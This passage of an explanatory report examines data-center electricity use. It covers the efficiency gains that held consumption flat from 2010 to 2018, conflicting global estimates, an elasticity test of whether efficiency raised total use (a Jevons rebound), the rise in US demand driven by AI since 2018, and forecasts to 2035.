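Most of the gain came from running more instances on each server. The average server ran five times as many in 2018 as in 2010. Virtualization software makes this possible by dividing one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which works like a separate computer. With the US model's 2010 figures, five servers each running at 10% utilization draw a total of 1,155 watts. One server doing all their work runs at 55%, including an allowance of five percentage points for the virtualization software, and draws 298 watts.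 This saves about three quarters of the electricity without any improvement in the hardware. In Axios' *Study*, Masanet compares the change to moving commuters from cars to buses, because a bus uses more energy than a car but much less per passenger.

The electricity servers needed for a given amount of computing also fell by a factor of four, but this hardly reduced the power each machine drew. The published totals imply that computing equipment, including storage and networks, used about 8% more electricity per server in 2018 than in 2010. Faster processors allowed each server to run more instances on similar power. The fourfold gain in server efficiency and the fivefold rise in instances per server therefore overlap, and multiplying them would count some of the improvement twice.

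Storage became denser. In the US model, an average hard disk held 0.9 terabytes and drew 11.3 watts in 2010, and was expected to hold 10 terabytes and draw 6.5 watts in 2020. Worldwide, drives' electricity use per terabyte fell almost tenfold between 2010 and 2018, but capacity grew 26-fold, so drives used more than two and a half times as much electricity in 2018 as in 2010.

Overhead also shrank, with average PUE falling by 25%. Google's *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever* reports an average PUE of 1.10 for the company's sites in 2019, compared with an industry average of 1.67.

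The move from small server rooms to large cloud sites helped raise utilization and lower overhead. In the US model, servers in companies' own data centers ran at 10% utilization in 2010, while those in hyperscale centers ran at 40%. Small company sites needed nearly seven times as much electricity as large service providers' sites for the same amount of processor use. Each workload that moved from a small site to a large one therefore lowered the average electricity used per unit of computing, even if neither site became more efficient.

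### Gains with a ceiling

Some of these improvements cannot continue for long. Cutting PUE from 2.0 to 1.1 reduces a site's electricity use by 45%, but eliminating the rest of the overhead would save only 9% of what remains. Raising a server's utilization from 10% to 50% lets it do five times as much work, but raising it further can at most double that. A company can close its server room and move to the cloud only once. Physics World's *Data centres risk spiralling energy costs* quotes the view that many of the gains came from correcting "pretty egregious energy wasting practices".

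The US model gives a rough estimate of how much electricity these operating improvements saved. In one scenario, Shehabi and colleagues assumed that processors improved as expected but utilization, idle power and PUE stayed near their 2010 levels. Data centers then used nearly 170 TWh in 2020, compared with 73 TWh on current trends. The operating improvements therefore cut US data-center electricity use by more than half, but most of them have a limit. If every site had adopted the best existing practices, the total would have been 45 TWh, so some of these savings were still available. Once they are used up, faster processors and denser drives can continue to save electricity, although processor efficiency had been improving more slowly since about 2000.

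### Instances, market data and the higher estimates

The 20% yearly gain is measured per instance, which is not a fixed amount of computation. The figure understates the improvement if the average instance did more work in 2018 than in 2010, and overstates it if cloud companies divided their servers into smaller virtual machines. Masanet told UC Santa Barbara that data centers have no standard measure comparable to a car's miles per gallon. This problem affects the electricity totals less because they are based on counts of equipment.

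Output also grew substantially by another measure. Shehabi and colleagues multiplied the number of processors in US servers by their utilization, which gave the equivalent of 4.1 million fully used processors in 2010 and 7.9 million in 2017. Because each processor had become much faster, they estimated that computing grew about tenfold.

Outsiders cannot easily check the equipment counts. Mytton and Ashtine examined 258 estimates in 46 publications and the 676 sources behind them. IDC's data, most of which are private, appeared in 43% of the publications, and data from the network-equipment maker Cisco in 30%. Broken links made 11% of the sources unavailable. Many estimates cite one another, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The review did not rank individual estimates, but Mytton later wrote in *How much energy do data centers use?* that only two groups, Masanet's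 and the Borderstep Institute in Berlin, had credible global models.

Hintemann and Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute put the 2018 total at 310 to 330 TWh, at least 50% above the Science figure. They scaled up from a detailed model of German data centers. *Data centers 2018. Efficiency gains are not enough* (Hintemann, 2020) reports that electricity use in those centers rose by 6% in 2018. Germany has only about 5% of the world's data centers, and a model built on them may overstate the global total if other countries moved to hyperscale sites sooner. The Science team's model began with the United States, which has about half of the world's hyperscale sites, and may understate the total. Masanet and Lei themselves called for better data on Asia, particularly China.

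A third approach uses company reports. Malmodin and Lundén, researchers at the telecom companies Ericsson and Telia, combined these reports with hardware sales data and estimated data-center electricity use at 220 TWh for 2015. Kamiya and Coroamă rated the quality of all these studies using their own judgment rather than fixed criteria.

| Estimate | Method | World total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
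| Masanet and colleagues | Equipment counts by region | 205 TWh in 2018 | High |
| Malmodin and Lundén | Company reports and hardware sales | 220 TWh in 2015 | High |
| Hintemann and Hinterholzer | Equipment counts, scaled up from Germany | 310–330 TWh in 2018 | Medium-high |
| Andrae and Edler, middle scenario | Traffic extrapolation | 397 TWh in 2015 | Low |

The two estimates for 2018 differ by about ten times the growth that the Science team found, so its figure of 6% growth is much less certain than it looks. The large efficiency gain is more certain. Even if electricity use had risen by 65%, from the Science team's 194 TWh in 2010 to Borderstep's 320 TWh in 2018, energy per instance would still have fallen by about three quarters.

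The result also depends on what counts as a data center. The *Science* total leaves out PCs, phones and telecom networks, whose operators used 242 TWh in 2015, according to Ericsson's *Global electricity usage of ICT network operators*. It also excludes cryptocurrency mining, which barely existed in 2010. Borderstep's estimate for 2018 rises to 400 TWh with mining included, which implies 70 to 90 TWh for mining. Adding that to the *Science* total would raise the increase from 6% to between 40 and 50%. Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, object that claims of a plateau also ignore the burdens of making the equipment, though they concede that the earlier studies were often more careful than the public story that followed.

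### The US plateau and the authors' warnings

US data centers followed a similar path. Their electricity use rose from 29 TWh in 2000 to 56 TWh in 2005, then by another 24% in the five years to 2010, which included a recession. It then stayed at about 70 TWh, just under 2% of national consumption, according to a news release on Berkeley Lab's 2016 study (Chao, 2016). Some analysts had expected it to pass 100 TWh before 2020. The US result only weakly confirms the global one, because many of the same researchers produced both and the global model was developed from the US one.

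Shehabi and colleagues warned in 2018 that the stability in electricity use "may be a limited phenomenon". As more computing moved to the most efficient sites, less waste would remain to cut, while demand continued to grow exponentially. They also identified a gap in their model, which assumed that GPUs would not change servers' energy use before 2020 because only about 5% of servers shipped in 2016 contained any. They expected AI to make GPUs more common, however.

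The Science team was somewhat more optimistic about the near term, calculating that the remaining efficiency potential could absorb the next doubling of demand if industry and governments kept pursuing it. Masanet told Quartz that this doubling would take three to five years and that demand would probably outpace efficiency later in the 2020s. Andrae, who had reviewed the paper, replied that Masanet was probably underestimating the effect of AI. The team projected that data centers would use about 210 TWh in 2023, whereas Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that they used 300 to 380 TWh.

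## Whether efficiency gains raised total electricity use

US data centers' electricity use more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, while their chips kept getting more efficient. This revived the argument that efficiency itself increases computing's electricity use. Testing that directly would require knowing how much electricity data centers would have used if their equipment had improved more slowly, which nobody can observe. Prices allow an indirect test, because a more efficient computer makes each computation cheaper and buyers respond by using more.

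### The elasticity test

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose electricity makes up a share s of the cost of computing, and efficiency improves by a small amount, x%. Each computation then needs about x% less electricity, so its cost falls by sx%. If sellers pass the saving on, demand rises by sεx%. Electricity use is demand multiplied by electricity per computation, so the net effect is:

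change in electricity use ≈ (sε − 1)x%

The rebound is therefore sε, and the efficiency gain alone raises electricity use only if sε exceeds 1.

Electricity is often a minor part of the cost of computing. A hypothetical AI chip that costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws 1 kW around the clock uses about $3,500 of electricity at 8 cents per kWh, roughly a tenth of the total. With that share (s = 0.1) and an elasticity of ε = 2, the rebound is 20%. Doubling efficiency then multiplies electricity use by 2^(0.2 − 1), or about 0.57, a fall of about 43%. Electricity use would rise only if the elasticity exceeded 10.

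Koomey makes a similar argument without algebra in a 2025 NVIDIA-funded report with two coauthors. Energy is only one cost of computing, so better energy efficiency need not lead people to compute much more. People adopt a new technology quickly when its benefits far exceed its costs, and Koomey thinks this explains the growth of computing better than energy efficiency does.

One objection is that energy efficiency rarely improves alone. Smaller transistors also lower the hardware cost of each computation. If all costs fall by the same percentage, s is in effect 1, and electricity use rises if the elasticity of demand is above 1 rather than 10. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) finds nearly the same threshold for a proposal to have cryptocurrency miners do useful calculations in place of useless ones. The mining reward would then subsidize useful computing. In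 an example with an elasticity of 3, the subsidy cuts the price by a sixth and raises demand by half. Total electricity use rises by 20%, even though the useless calculations have stopped.

Whether such an increase counts as a Jevons effect depends on why one is asking. A utility planning for better chips can treat the fall in energy and hardware costs as one change, but a government considering an energy-efficiency standard needs to know the effect of efficiency alone, which is much smaller.

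The test also assumes that data centers can buy as much power as they want. A site with a 100-megawatt connection and more customers than it can serve will use all 100 megawatts however efficient its chips are. Doubling efficiency doubles its output but saves no electricity, which is a rebound of 100%. The rebound exceeds 100% if the extra revenue per megawatt leads the owner to build more sites or secure more power.

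### Bounds on the rebound from 2010 to 2018

The number of compute instances grew 6.5-fold during the plateau. If demand had stayed at its 2010 level, the world's data centers would have needed about 32 TWh in 2018 (205 ÷ 6.5), 162 TWh less than the 194 TWh they used in 2010. They actually used 205 TWh, so growth in demand added 173 TWh. The rebound could range from zero, if efficiency caused none of that growth, to about 107% (173 ÷ 162), if it caused all of it.

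On these figures, a Jevons effect requires that efficiency caused at least 94% of the growth in demand. That seems unlikely, because many people and businesses were moving online for other reasons. But the result depends heavily on the disputed total for 2018. With the Borderstep Institute's estimate of 320 TWh, the upper bound rises to about 187%, and efficiency need only have caused a little over half of the growth.

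Plausible elasticities do not narrow the range much. Efficiency improved about sixfold over the period. With s = 0.1 and an elasticity of 1.2, this would have raised demand for computing by about a quarter, so other causes would account for most of the growth. If all costs had fallen as fast as energy per instance, the same elasticity would have raised demand almost ninefold, more than it actually grew. The plateau therefore refutes forecasts that scale electricity use with computing, but it does not establish whether there was a large rebound.

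### Estimates of elasticity

The figure of 1.2 comes from Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, who estimated demand for Amazon's early cloud-computing service in 2013. Hull and Sattath cite it along with two more recent, lower estimates. One study found average elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, and Brand and colleagues found about 0.5 for a cloud market with both fixed and fluctuating prices. All three estimates are for rented virtual machines, not computing in general.

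*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the elasticity of demand for AI using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Better models cost more and also attract more use, which obscures the effect of price. The team therefore measured how a host's sales of an open-source model changed when its price changed relative to those of other companies hosting the same model.

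In 32,539 daily observations, the estimated elasticity was 0.55 without controlling for the model and 1.08 after controlling for it. The preferred estimate, which also controls for lasting differences between hosts and each model's daily popularity, was 1.11 (standard error 0.22), which is statistically indistinguishable from 1.

Even 1.11 is probably too high an estimate of how much the whole market responds to price. When one host cuts its price, much of its new business may come from rivals that offer the same model, which leaves total use unchanged. OpenRouter's software also considers price when choosing hosts for customers. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They leave the long run open because firms take time to adopt AI and may respond much more to years of falling prices than to a daily change.

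The table applies the formula to each estimate.

| Market | Elasticity | Rebound if only electricity costs fall (s = 0.1) | Rebound if all costs fall together (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, fixed and fluctuating prices (Brand and colleagues) | 0.5 | 5% | 50% |
| Cloud, groups of virtual machines | 0.63–0.94 | 6–9% | 63–94% |
| Amazon's cloud, 2013 (Jiang, Lee and Zomaya) | 1.2 | 12% | 120% |
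| AI tokens, including switching between hosts (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.11 | 11% | 111% |

Two works give theoretical reasons to expect a larger response in the long run, though neither measures it. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for computing has no natural saturation point in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, because extra computing can improve their answers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models two responses to cheaper AI, a larger market for AI services and more intensive use of computing by those services. The second response could push the elasticity above 1 even if the first is moderate.

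The OpenRouter data are consistent with this idea. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant as they moved to better models. If those models need more computation per token, counting tokens understates the growth in computation.

*Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a finding by Meta that its AI electricity demand kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. This supports the idea that efficiency gains can increase demand, but it doesn't establish how much demand would have grown without them. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that cheaper tokens had not caused a surge in demand for the best models, which suggests the response is limited, at least for the most expensive products.

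### Electricity use since 2018

According to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), US data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. The US plateau therefore ended around 2017. *New report out today* (Koomey, 2026) puts data centers' share of US electricity at about 2% in 2020 and 4.4% in 2023, although the two figures come from different organizations. Berkeley Lab's latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity.

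Data centers worldwide used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by Enlit World in April 2026. This is 2.4 times the *Science* team's total of 205 TWh for 2018, but the two series differ in what they include, so the ratio is not a reliable measure of growth. Estimates differ widely even for one country and year. Canary Media cites nearly 313 TWh for US data centers in 2025, while Smith and colleagues' 2024 estimate, increased by their projected growth of 22%, implies about 234 TWh.

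The growth came from more servers and from more electricity per server. Electricity use per server had fallen by almost a fifth worldwide during the plateau, but in the United States it rose by about a third from 2018 to 2024, while the number of servers rose from 16.3 million to 30.9 million. Of the 2024 servers, 4.2 million contained GPUs or other AI chips, which draw far more power than ordinary processors. Smith and colleagues found that successive generations of hardware did more computing per kWh, but that demand grew faster.

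Some of the savings that had held electricity use down were also running out. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the big AI companies started in hyperscale data centers, so they could not save electricity by moving out of inefficient server rooms. Meanwhile, each task began to require more computing. Reasoning models generate more tokens than earlier chatbots, and AI agents may call a model many times to complete one request.

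Efficiency also improved rapidly during the plateau, so efficiency gains alone cannot explain why US use began to grow rapidly around 2017. AI gave companies a new reason to buy computing. According to Koomey, in the early stage of the boom they bought all the AI equipment they could get, regardless of its efficiency.

Mills's argument is stronger over longer periods. The AI computing that runs on NVIDIA's 2024 chips would need about 32 times as much electricity at the rated efficiency of NVIDIA's 2016 chip, and companies would do far less of it. Much of the current demand therefore depended on efficiency gains. Koomey accepts part of this, writing that AI researchers put all their efficiency gains into better performance, so electricity use rose. But if chips had improved half as fast, AI might use either more or less electricity today, depending on the long-run elasticity, which nobody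 has measured.

### Forecasts to 2030 and 2035

Smith and colleagues project that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh (9.5 to 15.3%). They build this estimate up from expected shipments of servers and AI chips. The most important assumption they tested concerns servers that answer users' requests. If these servers are busy 30% of the time instead of 20%, and draw 30% of their rated power when idle instead of 20%, the total rises by 21%. If chip shipments are 15% lower, the total falls by 11%.

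Other forecasters have raised their projections rapidly. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US data-center demand in 2035 from 106 gigawatts in December 2025 to 194 gigawatts seven months later. The new figure is about 2.5 times the firm's April 2025 projection. S&P Global (2026) reports a similar revision by its 451 Research unit, whose figures include cryptocurrency mining. The range in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), is 60% higher than in the institute's previous scenarios.

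| Forecaster | US quantity | Earlier forecast | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | Electricity use in 2028 | 325–580 TWh (2024) | 464 TWh |
| Berkeley Lab | Electricity use in 2030 | – | 649 TWh (521–843) |
| EPRI | Share of electricity in 2030 | – | 9–17% |
| 451 Research | Grid power in 2030 | 117 GW (June 2025) | 183 GW |
| BloombergNEF | Demand in 2035 | 106 GW (December 2025) | 194 GW |

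Data centers rarely draw all the power they request, so their yearly electricity use cannot be calculated from requested gigawatts alone. Smith and colleagues estimate that their 649 TWh would require 148 gigawatts of grid connections if data centers used half of that capacity on average.

In an August 2026 talk, Koomey argued that conventional forecasts are probably at the high end of the plausible range. They assume that bigger models trained on more data will keep bringing benefits, although developers have already used most of the good data. AI companies charge much less than their services cost to deliver, and Koomey expects demand to weaken as this changes. Local opposition and shortages of power equipment could slow construction, while smaller models and specialized chips could provide the same services with less electricity.

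Koomey also distrusts the data behind many utility forecasts. Developers ask several utilities for power before choosing a site, so utilities may count the same project more than once, and both developers and utilities have incentives to exaggerate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* reports that the utility AEP Ohio's queue of requests fell from 30 to 13 gigawatts when it imposed stricter requirements on applicants in 2025. These problems matter because utilities' combined forecast of five-year growth in US peak demand rose from 24 gigawatts in 2022 to 166 in 2025, with data centers accounting for about 55% of the latest figure, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025).

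Duplicate requests cannot explain Berkeley Lab's projection, however, because it is based on equipment shipments. Even its low case is 2.7 times the electricity use of 2024. But shipments are also hard to forecast, because orders extend only six months to two years ahead. Market analysts recently cut their estimates of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, although they also expect each chip to be more powerful. Berkeley Lab also assumes that all custom AI chips go to the United States, which probably makes its projection somewhat too high.

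Koomey's argument about prices is stronger when demand for AI is elastic, while the argument about efficiency is stronger when it is inelastic. If the elasticity is 0.5, doubling the price of AI reduces its use by only 29%, but efficiency gains save a lot of electricity. If the elasticity is well above 1, higher prices reduce use sharply, but efficiency gains that make AI cheaper may save little or nothing. Mytton also notes that efficiency gains may not save electricity when demand is elastic, but agrees with Koomey in doubting the most extreme scenarios, because companies have a strong financial incentive to improve efficiency. Koomey presents this doubt as a judgment and expects rapid growth in the near term. Beyond a few years, Koomey thinks nobody knows how much electricity AI will use, and wants planners to consider scenarios in which AI's electricity use declines.

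Forecasts can also be too low. In June 2025, 451 Research expected US data centers to need 58 gigawatts by the end of that year, but demand reached 64.4. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory made a larger error in 2016, projecting that data centers' electricity use would rise by 4% between 2014 and 2020, from 70 to 73 TWh. By the laboratory's later estimates, use rose by about 27% in four years, from roughly 60 TWh in 2014 to 76 TWh in 2018. Use from 2018 to 2020 was higher than in any of the 2016 report's scenarios, and Shehabi and colleagues attribute the underestimate to the rise of AI.

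Forecasts of electricity demand can cause harm whether they are too high or too low. In the 1970s, a public power agency in Washington State began building five nuclear plants because forecasters expected demand to keep growing by 7% a year. Demand fell far short, the agency completed only one plant, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. In August 2020, California's demand exceeded planners' targets during a heat wave, and nearly half a million people lost power.
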